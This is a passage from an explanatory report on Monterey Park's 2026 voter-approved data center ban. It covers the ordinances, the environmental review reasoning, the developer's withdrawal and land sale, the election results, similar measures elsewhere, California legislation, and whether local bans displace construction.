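All three ordinances apply retroactively to June 21, 2023, apparently the day the council approved data centers in the Marketplace area. The council seems to have wanted to undo every rule that had expressly allowed data centers, so that nobody could still claim a right under those rules.

The date probably made very little practical difference. The city had not approved any data center in that period, so nobody had a vested right to lose, and backdating the ban could not alone have taken one away.

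### Are ordinary server rooms still legal?

The ordinances allow an "associated data room or server room" anywhere in the city. It must be an enclosed space that a business or institution uses "solely in conjunction with" the main activity on the same site, and it cannot be used to process data commercially for outsiders. Carrie, the attorney from District 5, had asked for such an exception several times because she did not want the ban to cover legitimate servers.

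Zoning cannot permit something the general plan prohibits, and Measure NDC bans any "dedicated space" that fits its definition, with no exception for server rooms. Most server rooms do not fit the definition because they are small and mainly serve people in the building, so the ordinance's exception only confirms what the measure already allows. That exception might not be enough to permit a large server room with many outside users.

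Measure NDC directs the council to write zoning rules to carry it out, and courts usually defer to a city's reading of its own general plan. The city could therefore reasonably answer that it had explained what "data center" means in practice. But an opponent could reply that voters asked for a broad reading and repealed every rule that conflicts with the measure. Four examples show where this disagreement might matter.

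A hospital's server room is almost certainly legal under the ban because it stores records and runs equipment for the patients and staff in the building, which supports the site's main use. It should remain legal even if some doctors log in from home. The hospital would have a weaker case if it also stored records for several other hospitals there, because the room would no longer serve only the activity on that site.

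**A telephone exchange** is a harder case. Modern exchanges are full of networked computers and distribute large amounts of data to people elsewhere. The server room exception would not apply, since moving that data is the building's main use. The phone company could argue that an exchange passes data along but does not store and process it in the measure's sense. It could also cite federal law, because a city may not effectively prohibit telecommunications service and the measure calls for a reading consistent with federal law. An exchange would therefore probably be allowed. If the company rented its spare floor space to a cloud provider, that part of the building would probably be an illegal data center.

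**A university's computing cluster** comes closest to a real conflict. A cluster is a group of computers that work together on large calculations, such as climate models. If only the university's own students and researchers used it, the council's exception should cover it, even if they often worked remotely. Measure NDC might still prohibit it, because a big cluster in its own room fits all four parts of the definition. If researchers at other universities also used it, the exception would probably not apply. The University of California is generally exempt from city zoning, so the problem would mainly affect private universities.

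**An office that rents out spare servers** is the easiest case. Its server room falls outside the exception because it processes data for outsiders. If the office has only a few machines, it might not be a "data center" under Measure NDC, but it could still be breaking the zoning rules.

A more common case lies between these. A software company might have an office in Saturn Park and run its product for paying customers on a room full of its own servers. The company could argue that its main use is an office, which the servers support, while the city could argue that the servers are the product because the company's business is processing other people's data. A business park meant for technology companies is likely to attract such firms, so the city would do well to publish guidance before one applies. Many of these firms would avoid the question by renting computing power in another city.

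The ban covers batteries only as part of a data center, so it does not apply to separate battery storage facilities, which hold electricity for the grid. On April 20, many speakers asked for a second ban on these facilities because they feared fires. The council told staff to research the subject. Council Member Vinh Ngo noted that some state laws override local rules on battery storage.

### Why was there no environmental study of the ban?

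Because the council had put the measure on the ballot, the city had to consider whether the ban needed a study under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). It decided that the ban did not need one. CEQA would not have applied if residents had put the same measure on the ballot by collecting signatures.

The distinction comes from *Friends of Sierra Madre v. City of Sierra Madre* (2001). The council of Sierra Madre, another city in the San Gabriel Valley, had asked voters to take 29 properties off the city's list of historic landmarks. Voters agreed, but the California Supreme Court threw out the result because the council had skipped environmental review. A council generally has to put an initiative on the ballot once residents qualify it, but it chooses whether to submit a measure of its own, and voters may assume that it has looked into the consequences of that measure.

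The case does not require a full environmental impact report for every council measure. It requires the council to follow CEQA before it calls the vote, and that can mean finding that the measure is exempt. The City of Monterey Park cited the case in its resolution and gave four reasons why no further review was necessary:

- The ban would not lead to any foreseeable physical change in the environment.
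- It could not have a significant environmental effect.
- It was not a "project," CEQA's term for an activity that requires review.
- The environmental report on the Land Use Element, which the city had certified in 2019, already covered it.

The city's only explanation for the first two was that "a prohibition on data centers means they cannot be constructed." This is a good argument, because the ban made it harder to build something and permitted nothing new in its place. In Sierra Madre, by contrast, taking houses off the list made it easier for owners to demolish them.

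The best objection is that a ban in one city may push data centers into another. In a 2007 case about limits on housing near an air force base, the California Supreme Court accepted that CEQA can apply to development that a rule displaces, but still found those limits exempt. Someone challenging Monterey Park would have needed to show where a displaced data center was likely to go, which is hard when developers can choose among many cities and states.

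The fourth reason fits poorly with the third, since a city doesn't need an earlier report on something that is not a project. Lawyers often include reasons like these as alternatives in case a judge rejects one. As a result, the City of Monterey Park told the county that "this project does not constitute a project" in an official form, *Ballot Proposition Prohibiting Data Centers* (2026).

The city was less consistent about the moratorium. In its notice of the March hearing, the City of Monterey Park (2026) said the extension was exempt as a "minor" change to land use rules, which is a strange description of a freeze on a whole type of building. A week after the vote, the city filed *Moratorium Prohibiting Pending and New Data Centers* (City of Monterey Park, 2026), where it said instead that the extension was exempt because it could not harm the environment. That was the better reason, and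 a court would probably have accepted it.

The deadlines for challenging these decisions under CEQA were short. A challenge is normally due within 30 days after a city files a notice like the one for the ballot measure, so that deadline was April 9, almost eight weeks before the election. For the zoning ban, the City of Monterey Park's *Prohibition on Data Centers* (2026) went on file with the county on May 8, starting a 35-day period that ended on June 12.

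## Why did the developer withdraw, and how did the city vote?

HMC StratCap withdrew on March 31, 2026. By then it had almost no chance of approval, and the fund that owned the land wanted its money for a project in Sydney. On June 2, voters approved Measure NDC by 10,388 votes to 1,372. Ten days later, the fund agreed to sell both of its Monterey Park properties for about what it had paid.

### The withdrawal

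At the March hearing, Bryan Marsh said the company preferred not to sue but had to "protect our legal rights." Less than four weeks later, the company withdrew its application. In its letter, it cited the city's new restrictions and the coming vote. "These regulations are not conducive for data center development," it wrote, as quoted in Christopher's *You're a liar*. Huang reported that the company also promised not to fight the ballot measure.

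The developer withdrew on March 31, when the moratorium was the only restriction in force, because of what the council and the voters were about to do. Some accounts date the withdrawal too late. The Real Deal (2026) puts it in April, and Gadget Review's *How Monterey Park Just Blocked a 250,000-Square-Foot AI Data Center* dates it to the day after the council passed its ordinances on April 20, although CoStar had already reported it on April 6.

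Mayor Elizabeth Yang wrote on social media that the council had adopted the moratorium and the ballot measure "so the community could decide," and that this "was always the goal." That overstates the council's consistency, because in January it had asked staff for a ban it could adopt on its own.

Fighting the measure would have made little sense for the company. Even if voters had rejected the ban, the company would still have needed a development agreement from a council that had unanimously put the ban on the ballot.

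### What did the owner tell its investors?

DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, the HMC Capital fund that owned the land, announced the withdrawal to the Australian stock exchange on April 7. The fund said it had acted on advice from the council that approval was "uncertain." This understated the obstacles, since the project faced a moratorium until January 2027 and a vote on a permanent ban. The notice did not mention the moratorium, the vote or the protests.

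The notice listed the value of the two Los Angeles properties as US$71 million, and a footnote dated that figure December 31, 2025. Brandon How (2026), in *DigiCo withdraws plans for LA data centre project*, mistakenly applied the date to the project's approval, reporting that it had been uncertain "as at 31 December 2025." DigiCo did not say when it had received the council's advice. The error suggests that the company knew the project was in trouble in December, before the council had adopted any restriction.

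How also described the plan as two adjacent data centers with a combined capacity of 66 MW, which supports the view that DigiCo's earlier 66 MW figure covered both properties.

DigiCo also had a financial reason to leave. At the end of 2025 it had net debt of A$1.5 billion and gearing (debt relative to assets) of 36 percent. Morningstar's *ASX data center player sells US assets to bolster balance sheet* reported that investors had grown increasingly worried about its finances. DigiCo also wanted to spend heavily on expanding its main Sydney data center, which it called its "most compelling growth opportunity."

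On May 6 DigiCo Infrastructure REIT announced the sale of its Chicago data center for US$750 million. It also said in the announcement, *Sale of CHI1 and Strengthened Balance Sheet* (2026), that selling the Monterey Park properties was in its investors' best interests. The fund expected the Chicago sale alone to cut gearing to 17 percent. Its securities rose more than 20 percent during the day, according to Morningstar.

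The debt helps explain why the company didn't wait, because holding an empty office building through an election and a lawsuit would have tied up about US$71 million that the fund could use in Sydney. The debt doesn't explain why the project failed, since the land would have been worth more to a seller with permission for a data center than without it.

### The campaign for Measure NDC

The campaign continued after the developer left. In *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026), published by Colorado Boulevard on April 4, Je-Show Yang warned that voters still had to turn out and the council had to pass a strong ordinance. Yang, the health advocate who had criticized the project in the same publication the year before, was now managing the Yes campaign. Judy Chu, the area's member of Congress, and State Senator Sasha Renée Pérez had endorsed the campaign.

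The campaign could draw on volunteers who had knocked on doors that winter, speaking Spanish, Chinese and English. Leaflets in English alone would have missed many of the city's voters. Activists had also set up a mahjong parlor and put on a lion dance to bring Chinese residents to the meetings at City Hall, according to Christopher.

All five council members, including Mayor Yang, signed the official argument for the measure, *Vote Yes on Measure* (Yang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). It never mentions the Saturn Street project, a prudent omission given how much a ballot argument had hurt Costa Mesa in court.

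As a guide to the issue, the argument was uneven:

| The council's argument | How it compares with the Saturn Street project |
|---|---|
| Data centers can use "millions of gallons of water" for cooling. | The cooling system would have used almost none. |
| Their backup diesel generators can pollute the air. | The city never estimated the generators' full effect. |
| Cooling systems make noise day and night. | The project was close to the night limit, and possibly over it. |
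| They create few local jobs. | The city expected up to 26 workers in the building over a full day. |
| They "pay some taxes." | City staff projected $5 million a year. |
| They strain the fire and police services. | The developer denied this, and the council gave no evidence for it. |

The council's argument began with water, which was the weakest of these points against the Saturn Street project that had started the dispute. The council was writing about data centers in general, many of which use a lot of water, but most voters would have been thinking of Saturn Street.

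The council made a better point last, when it warned that data centers are very hard to remove once a city allows them. An owner who has lawfully built one normally has a right to keep operating it, so a city that has doubts should act before construction.

Nobody seems to have submitted an argument against the measure; Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Measures Appearing on the Ballot* (2026) lists its opponents as "None submitted." The construction unions had defended the project for months but no longer had a particular job to defend. Because the Yes campaign had no organized opponent to outspend, the size of its budget matters little in judging the result.

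### The result

The certified count was 88.33 percent in favor, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Election Statistics* (2026). Fox Business had reported a slightly earlier count, with 77 fewer votes, of 10,321 to 1,362, or 88.34 percent in favor.

Many early stories reported 86 percent because the county was still counting ballots. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* (2026), published the day after the election, said only that "most of the votes" were in. More than four fifths of the county's voters used mail ballots, which California accepts up to a week after election day if voters sent them by then. The share in favor rose after the first reports, so the ballots counted later must have favored the ban even more strongly than the earlier ones.

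Measure NDC was the only city contest on Monterey Park's ballot that day, so its turnout can't be compared with that of another local race. Ballot Book's *City of Monterey Park* lists 32,715 voters in the city but doesn't date the figure. If that figure is used, about 36 percent of the city's voters voted on the measure, close to the county's overall turnout of 37.8 percent. Turnout in the city was probably a little higher than 36 percent, because some people will have voted for governor and left the measure blank.

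A comparison with June 2022 gives a similar result. Measure NDC drew 11 percent more votes than that month's race for city clerk, which drew 10,560. The 2026 ballot also had an open race for governor, which would have brought out more people anyway. The data center issue may have raised turnout a little, but these numbers don't show a surge.

### How much does a one-sided election reveal?

Measure NDC's margin was large even for an unopposed measure. Voters in Los Angeles County decided 25 city, school and other local measures that day, and 21 of them, including Measure NDC, had no listed opponents. Among the other 20, the median Yes vote was about 63 percent, and the highest was 77 percent, for a school bond in South Pasadena. Inglewood voters rejected one of the 20, which would have legalized some fireworks.

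Measure NDC had the highest Yes vote of all 25 measures, though most of the others were taxes or bonds, which voters are less willing to approve than a ban that costs them nothing.

To defeat the measure with the same turnout, a well-funded No campaign would have had to change the minds of 4,508 people, or 43 percent of those who voted Yes. Campaign spending has changed votes on that scale in some California ballot fights, but usually over complicated statewide measures that people knew little about in advance, whereas Monterey Park had been arguing about data centers for six months.

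The result is weaker evidence of what residents would have accepted in exchange for a data center. By June the developer had withdrawn, along with its offer of $5 million a year, a park and construction jobs, and the council's ban was already in force. Residents who voted Yes therefore gave up nothing that was still on offer. Nobody asked them about a smaller building with quieter fans, cleaner generators and a guaranteed payment to the city, though some might have voted differently on that proposal.

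The slanted ballot question and the lack of a written opposing argument probably also widened the margin, but they are unlikely to account for all 38 points by which the Yes vote exceeded a bare majority.

The vote also measured only the opinion of people who took part. Just under a third of registered voters chose the ban, and residents who were not citizens could not vote. This is normal for a June city election, and the same limits would have applied if the measure had failed.

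### Was it the first ban of its kind?

Monterey Park was not the first American city to ban data centers, or even the first government in Monterey Park to do so, since the council had acted six weeks before the voters. Neighboring Alhambra had also recently banned them in an update to its zoning code, according to Governing. Nor was Measure NDC the only data center question to go before voters in 2026. Ballotpedia listed four others that year:

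| Place | What voters were asked to decide |
|---|---|
| Augusta Township, Michigan | Whether to uphold the rezoning of land for one proposed data center |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Whether the city needs voters' approval for projects over $450 million on one former industrial site |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Whether the city needs voters' approval for large special tax districts, which can help pay for development |
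| Boulder City, Nevada | Whether to allow data centers in one area |

None of these would have banned data centers throughout a city. The two Wisconsin measures applied to any project or tax district above a certain size, whether or not it involved a data center.

Monterey Park therefore appears to be the first American city whose voters directly enacted a permanent, citywide ban on data centers. In April, the campaign expected only that it would be the first such ban in California. The national claim remains uncertain because Ballotpedia said there were "at least" five measures, and a small town's ban could have gone unnoticed, especially in New England, where many towns decide their zoning at open meetings of residents.

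Governing called the measure the most permanent data center ban anywhere, which is fair if the comparison is with bans that a council can repeal.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the vote showed that the area was "closed for business" for data centers and for "other significant economic development projects." The ban does close the city to data centers, but the claim about other projects is doubtful because the ban doesn't restrict any other kind of building. Less than three weeks after the election, the city posted a notice, *159 unit condo development, 8 live/work units, 8 very low income units* (City of Monterey Park, 2026), for condominiums nearby at 2100 Saturn Street and 601 Potrero Grande Drive. The builder, the Olson Company, must have started planning long before June, and homes don't bring permanent jobs, but the company evidently still thought Monterey Park was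 worth investing in.

### What happened to the Saturn Street property?

When DigiCo withdrew, it said it would work with the city to find another use for its 33 acres. It also said it wanted to recycle "the capital invested in both sites," which in practice meant selling them. On June 12 it signed a conditional agreement to sell both at a price "broadly in line with the acquisition price," according to DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Enters into a Conditional Agreement to Sell LAX1 and LAX2 Sites* (2026).

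The fund had paid US$72.5 million for the two properties, according to prices in Real Estate Source. DigiCo did not publish the sale price, but its other figures allow a rough check. In August, Motley Fool Australia's *DigiCo Infrastructure REIT posts FY26 earnings beat, outlines expansion plans* (2026) reported that the Chicago and Los Angeles sales together should bring in about A$470 million after costs and debt. DigiCo had earlier expected about A$360 million from Chicago, which leaves about A$110 million for Los Angeles, or US$78 million at the exchange rate DigiCo used. That is close enough to US$72.5 million to make the company's description believable, since both Australian dollar figures are rounded and the Chicago estimate may have changed.

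DigiCo therefore seems to have recovered the price of the land but not what it spent on plans, consultants, lawyers and interest. It also lost the profit it had hoped to make from a data center, but it never had to pay the extra US$10 million that depended on approval.

The sale also weakens the claim the company had threatened to make, that a ban would amount to taking its property. The buyer agreed to the price after the council and the voters had banned data centers. If the land was still worth about what DigiCo had paid, the ban had not destroyed much of its value, and a court would have been very unlikely to award compensation.

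DigiCo expected the sale to close between July and December 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have named the buyer or announced that the sale is complete. The agreement was subject to "customary conditions," so the sale could still fall through.

No one seems to have announced a new project for 1977 Saturn Street. The Olson Company's condominiums are on different land. According to CoStar, Mayor Yang said in April that the city was considering wider changes to its housing and land use plans, which could go to voters as soon as November. A new owner could propose some housing before any such vote, because the zoning already allows buildings that combine homes with businesses.

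## Have other places followed, and does a local ban change how much is built?

Many places have restricted data centers since Monterey Park did, but most of them probably would have done so anyway. The effect on construction is harder to judge. One small city's ban mainly changes where a data center goes, but hundreds of restrictions together could slow building in regions where few sites have enough power.

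### Alhambra and El Segundo

Neighboring Alhambra came closest to copying Monterey Park's ban. Its council had already prohibited data centers in office and industrial zones, and in July it voted to put a citywide ban on the November ballot, according to LAist's *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*. The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk (2026) listed the question as Measure DB.

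Voters seem to have approved the ban on November 3. *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia's election roundup (Bonatesta, 2026), lists one full ban in California among the measures that passed that day. Opponents of data centers lost only in North Dakota.

Some of the same people worked on both campaigns. Andrew Yip, an Alhambra resident, had helped organize the opposition in Monterey Park with SGV Progressive Action. He told Alhambra's council that the name "Measure NDC" had left some opponents of data centers unsure whether to vote yes or no, and suggested an acronym like BAN.

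Alhambra wrote its own text, however, and it is better than Monterey Park's in one respect. It exempts data facilities that only support another main use on the same site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026), a summary of city and court documents. Monterey Park's council deleted a similar exemption from its measure in March. A hospital or private college therefore has clearer protection for its servers in Alhambra than in Monterey Park.

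Governing reported that three other neighboring cities, Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park, had adopted temporary moratoriums by the time Monterey Park's election was over.

Residents of El Segundo, near Los Angeles's main airport, stopped a data center without a ban, and their opposition seems to have arisen separately from Monterey Park's. A company called Eight Form wanted to replace a Hyatt Place hotel with a five-story data center of 230,780 square feet and 50 MW, nearly the same size as the Saturn Street project. Residents objected to the noise, the water and electricity use, and the location. On July 9, managing partner Arjun Shokeen told the planning commission that he had "heard the community loud and clear" and withdrew the application, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Developer Withdraws Proposal To Convert El Segundo Hotel Into Data Center*. Shokeen may have had Monterey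 Park's vote five weeks earlier in mind, but he didn't mention it in the remarks that Oladimeji quotes.

By late October the nonprofit Food & Water Watch had counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans that California communities had passed or proposed since June. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Oakland and San Francisco had both adopted moratoriums that month. Santa Clara considered one too, and was also working on stricter rules for water use and air pollution. Los Angeles County put off a vote on banning the largest data centers from its unincorporated land because it received so many comments.

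### The national picture

Over 50 American counties had already banned data centers when Monterey Park was still considering a permanent ban, according to Caltech, so the city did not start the national movement. Almost all of those bans were short, though Royalton, Vermont, had adopted one for five years.

According to *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026), a national tracker had recorded 28 local measures restricting data centers by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The tracker includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoriums, so it doesn't show that 600 places are closed to data centers. Monterey Park alone can't explain growth on that scale, but it did provide an example of a permanent ban that a council could not repeal.

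On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. Bonatesta's list breaks down as follows:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Impose zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
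| Express opposition, with no legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, with no legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow or advance data centers at particular sites | 6 | Failed |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Failed |

Data center interests lost 40 of the 41 ballot votes, but the tally makes the country look more uniform than it is. Ohio held 21 of the votes, including four about separate pieces of land in Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were not legally binding. The votes also took place only where data centers were already contentious enough to reach a ballot, so these places are not a representative sample of American towns.

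The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where 24 percent of voters supported the proposed review, according to Inland News Today's *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed* (2026), a repost of a USA Today story. The review would also have applied to other kinds of development, so some people may have opposed it to avoid extra paperwork rather than because they supported data centers.

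Two of the places that Ballotpedia had listed alongside Monterey Park earlier in the year also voted that day. Boulder City, Nevada, rejected its proposal to allow data centers, and Janesville, Wisconsin, approved its rule on large projects. Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on a ban in December.

### What have courts said about these votes?

Monterey Park's council put its own measure on the ballot, whereas in Emporia, Kansas, and Trenton, Ohio, residents proposed bans by petition and the disputes went to court before anyone could vote.

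Emporia's ordinance would prohibit data centers that draw more than 10 MW at their peak or use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The Saturn Street project would have drawn nearly five times the power limit but stayed well below the water limit. The petition had enough signatures, but the city asked a county court whether residents could propose such a law. Kansas allows petitions for legislation but not for administrative decisions, and the city argued that this ordinance was administrative.

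On August 20, the court ordered the city to hold the vote. It also suspended any legal effect of the ordinance "regardless of the election outcome" until it makes a final decision or changes the order. Bonatesta counts three partial bans in Kansas among the winners, presumably including Emporia's. If so, residents won the election, but the city could not immediately enforce the ban.

Monterey Park's measure was much less exposed to this argument. It amended the general plan, and California courts treat such amendments as legislative.

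Residents of Trenton collected 336 valid signatures to propose adding a ban to the city charter. The council said they needed 820, or 10 percent of everyone eligible to vote. On September 1, in *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council*, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the 10 percent applied instead to the 1,277 votes cast at the last general municipal election, which lowered the requirement to 128 signatures. The court ordered the council to send the proposal to a special election.

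A company already building a data center in Trenton had joined the case on the council's side. The ruling did not settle whether a charter ban could stop that project, which may be difficult if the company has a vested right to finish it. Neither court decided whether banning data centers is itself legal, so the two cases offer little guidance on the claims that HMC StratCap threatened to make.

### What do polls show?

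Polls by different organizations have found similar levels of opposition. In July, the Public Policy Institute of California found that 73 percent of Californians did not want data centers in their communities, according to Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026). The national figure was seven in ten in Gallup's March poll and about 76 percent of voters in NBC's November exit polls.

Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback* reports that 70 percent of the state's voters were opposed in a poll commissioned by Net-Zero California, a group that supported stricter state laws. That is slightly less opposition than the Public Policy Institute found, which is some reassurance given that an advocacy group commissioned the poll.

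A question about "your community" can't separate people who want fewer data centers from people who want them somewhere else, because both would say no. The NBC poll also found that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" for 56 percent of voters in choosing a member of Congress, but that question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about losing a job to AI might have given the same answer as someone living beside a data center's diesel generator.

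### What did California do?

State Senator Sasha Renée Pérez introduced SB 978 on February 3, about two weeks after Monterey Park's council adopted its moratorium and told staff to draft a permanent ban. Residents had raised concerns with her about the Saturn Street project, according to Pasadena Now's *Pasadena Senator Proposes Banning Diesel Generators at California Data Centers* (2026). Her bill would have banned diesel backup generators, made data centers pay in advance for the power lines they needed, and required builders to pay prevailing wages.

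But the bill would not have applied to the Saturn Street project that inspired it, which would have drawn 49.9 MW. The limits on backup power covered only facilities that needed at least 75 MW, according to the text and amendments in CalMatters' *SB 978* (2026). An amended version treated adjacent properties with the same owner as one facility, even with a public road between them, so a second data center on DigiCo's neighboring property could have pushed the pair over 75 MW.

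The March 23 version of the bill no longer contained the diesel ban. A Senate committee held the bill on May 14, and it went no further.

Other bills became law on September 21, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven on data centers. He had vetoed a requirement for data centers to report their water use in 2025, and CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) called the signings a pivot from his past vetoes. The new laws make developers pay for the grid and water upgrades their projects need and disclose more about resource use, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026).

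The table compares some of the year's bills with the Saturn Street project. For every bill except SB 978, it uses the April draft described in Mayer Brown's *Proposed California Legislation Aims to Reshape Land Use Approvals for Data Centers* (2026). Lawmakers later amended some of those drafts.

| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on the Saturn Street project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 978 | No diesel backup, in its first version | None, because the project was below 75 MW | Held in committee |
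| SB 886 | Special electricity rates from 25 MW, with a fee for leaving early | Protection for other customers, if its 66-kilovolt line counted as transmission | Signed |
| SB 887 | No blanket exemptions from environmental review | Little, because the city had already prepared a study | Signed |
| AB 1577 | Reports on energy, generator fuel and noise | Better information on the subjects the city's study covered badly | Signed |
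| AB 2619 | Estimates and reports of water use | Little, because cooling would have used almost no water | Signed |
| AB 2170 | Translated documents and 60 days' notice within half a mile | More warning for neighbors, but only if the site counted as industrial land near an "overburdened community" | Not among the seven signed |

The draft of SB 887 accepted a mitigated negative declaration, the shorter environmental document that opponents criticized, so Monterey Park could still have used one. AB 2170 came closest to addressing residents' complaints about notice. Steven Kung's home, for example, was well within half a mile of the site.

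Some of the bills had opponents outside the industry. LAist reported that the League of California Cities and two county associations opposed a bill on water plans and upgrades. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition objected that the water rules singled out data centers, though other commercial users also consume a lot of water. Her criticism is fair, especially of a law that applies to air-cooled buildings like the one on Saturn Street.

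### Could the state or federal government override a local ban?

California's legislature could override Monterey Park's ban, including the part that voters approved. State law generally takes precedence over city zoning, and the state has already forced cities to accept housing they didn't want. The seven new laws do not appear to override local bans on data centers, and in 2026 the legislature was mostly making data centers harder to build.

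A bigger threat to local bans came from Proposition 45, a statewide initiative to change environmental review. CalMatters' *How Prop 45 could reshape California's fight over data centers* (2026) reported opponents' claim that it would make it easier for developers to force data centers on communities. Supporters replied that it did not cover data centers. A law professor at UC Berkeley thought the wording left that question to the courts, according to Daily Journal's *Prop. 45 opponents warn measure could streamline rural data centers* (2026).

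*BACA and Data Centers, Part II*, a legal analysis of what appears to be the same initiative under an earlier name, explains how the initiative could block local bans. Developers often keep their plans quiet until late in the process. If the initiative then prevented any change to the rules for a project, a city could not rezone the site once residents found out. Monterey Park followed this sequence, changing its rules after HMC StratCap had applied. The council might still have refused the Saturn Street project a development agreement, which the old rules required.

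Voters rejected Proposition 45 in November, according to CBS News' *Prop. 45, measure to change California's environmental review, rejected by voters*.

Congress could probably override local bans as well, since data centers serve customers across state lines. In 1996 it passed a similar law for cell towers, under which cities still have a say in where towers go but may not prohibit wireless service altogether. No comparable law appears to exist for data centers. A president could not normally cancel a city's zoning by executive order without authority from Congress, but could offer developers federal land, where city zoning generally doesn't apply.

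Lawmakers in nine states had proposed statewide moratoriums on data centers by the spring, according to S&P Global (2026). Lansing expects the next Congress to debate a national moratorium.

### Do bans just move data centers somewhere else?

Suppose a company needs a 36 MW data center and has ten equally good places to put it. If one city refuses, the company builds in another. Total capacity and electricity demand stay the same, but different people live with the noise and exhaust.

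Now suppose only three sites have enough power and other companies already want two of them. If the third is banned, the company must either wait for the utility to build more capacity or pay more for a worse site. Some customers may then decide they can manage with fewer servers. In this case, the ban reduces construction, at least for a while.

A company training an AI model can often choose among many states, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second in reaching the computers doesn't matter. Companies that serve users in Los Angeles, or need the Pacific connections at One Wilshire, have far fewer options. The Saturn Street design suited general cloud computing better than large-scale training, so the closest substitutes were probably other sites near Los Angeles.

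#### The Vernon project

The Australian developer Goodman and the operator DataBank were already building one of those substitutes, a 32 MW data center in Vernon, an industrial city less than ten miles from Saturn Street. They planned to open it in December 2026 with 6 MW and reach full capacity by September 2027, according to w.media's *Goodman advances Los Angeles data centre push as DigiCo withdraws* (2026).

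Goodman bought the Vernon land in 2023 and had its power and planning approvals by April 2026, so Monterey Park's ban did not push this building there. The ban may still have sent it customers, because a company that would have rented space on Saturn Street could rent it in Vernon instead. But if both projects had gone ahead, they would have given the region about twice as much new capacity as the Vernon building alone. That building can replace the Monterey Park data center only to the extent that it would otherwise have had empty space, and w.media describes supply in Los Angeles as tight.

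This is some evidence that a ban near Los Angeles slows building. It became more important when El Segundo also lost its 50 MW proposal, because Bisnow had named Monterey Park, Vernon and El Segundo among the few places in the area with suitable power. But the Mesa substation still had spare capacity after HMC StratCap withdrew, and Edison could use it for other customers, possibly including a data center in a nearby city that allows one.

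#### Where did the money go?

DigiCo's decisions show another kind of displacement, in which an investor's money can move much farther than its customers' demand. The company sold its American properties and directed money toward expanding its Sydney data center, which it already wanted to do. Servers in Australia are a poor replacement for servers in Los Angeles.

Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on land use, warned that California's legislation would push jobs and tax revenue to other states. A Stanford report made a similar argument and added that the state could lose "valuable AI talent," according to CalMatters (2025). CalMatters noted that people have made the same prediction about regulating many other industries, and that it often doesn't hold up under scrutiny.

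Monterey Park's ban could not have noticeably affected the world's supply of computing, because a single ban stops very little construction compared with the size of the industry. Goodman alone says it has 6,000 MW in its global "power bank," more than a hundred times the peak demand of the Saturn Street project.

Hundreds of restrictions differ from a single ban because each new one leaves developers fewer alternatives. Some builders were already changing their investment strategies after Monterey Park's vote, according to CoStar's *California city one of first to draw line on data centers*. Opposition doesn't always deter developers, though. In Imperial County, near the Mexican border, the developer of what would be California's largest data center was continuing with the project although residents and local officials had turned against it, CalMatters reported.

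Caltech counted at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. That count doesn't show how much construction opponents prevented, because a developer may build a cancelled project elsewhere, or may have proposed several sites while intending to use only one. Estimates of the computing capacity lost to local opposition are therefore probably too high. No published study seems to have tracked where the customers of blocked projects went.

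#### Does moving a data center make its pollution worse?

How moving a data center affects pollution depends on the kind of pollution. At full load and Edison's 2022 emissions rate, the Saturn Street project's electricity would have produced about 110,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. At the 2022 average rate for the United States, roughly 820 pounds per megawatt-hour, it would have produced about 163,000 metric tons. Moving the project to an average American grid would therefore have increased those emissions by almost half, while moving it to another city on Edison's grid would not have changed them.

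Diesel exhaust and noise mostly harm people nearby. The Saturn Street property was about 65 feet from the nearest homes, so an industrial or rural site farther from houses could expose fewer people to both. Building this data center elsewhere might have been worse for the climate but better for public health.

### Who should have to live near one?

Residents of Monterey Park had a good case for refusing the burdens of a data center that would mostly have served other people. Its clients could have been anywhere, its owner was an Australian fund, and few people would have worked in the building.

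A rough calculation suggests that most of the Saturn Street project's computing would have been for people outside Monterey Park. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 176,000 GWh of electricity in 2023. Divided equally among the population, Monterey Park's share would be about 31 GWh. The project could have used up to 14 times that amount. National use has grown since 2023, but even if it had doubled, the project could still have used up to seven times the city's share.

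The same calculation counts against banning all data centers. Monterey Park's residents still stream films, store photographs and use AI, but the commercial data centers that make this possible must now be elsewhere, near other people's homes. The sheet metal worker made this complaint at the March hearing.

Critics of local bans often say that rich towns use them to push unpopular buildings onto poor ones. Monterey Park is not especially rich by Los Angeles County standards, but its campaigners were unusually well organized. They could work through the technical documents and call on a network of volunteers. A poorer city without those advantages might have learned about the project only after its council had approved it.

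Vernon shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The city has only a few hundred residents, so few people can vote against a data center there. Residents of the crowded, mostly Latino neighborhoods around it have no vote in Vernon. Evelyn Moreno wrote to Monterey Park's council about growing up among sick neighbors in this part of the county, Southeast Los Angeles.

Displacement is less of a problem if the next town wants the data center. Harwood's voters rejected an extra review by about three to one, and a town may reasonably decide that the tax revenue justifies some noise. But a majority can accept a data center that only a few households will hear. Money doesn't always persuade people either. S&P Global reported that the Rock Volunteer Fire Department in Oklahoma refused $250,000 from Google because it feared losing public support.

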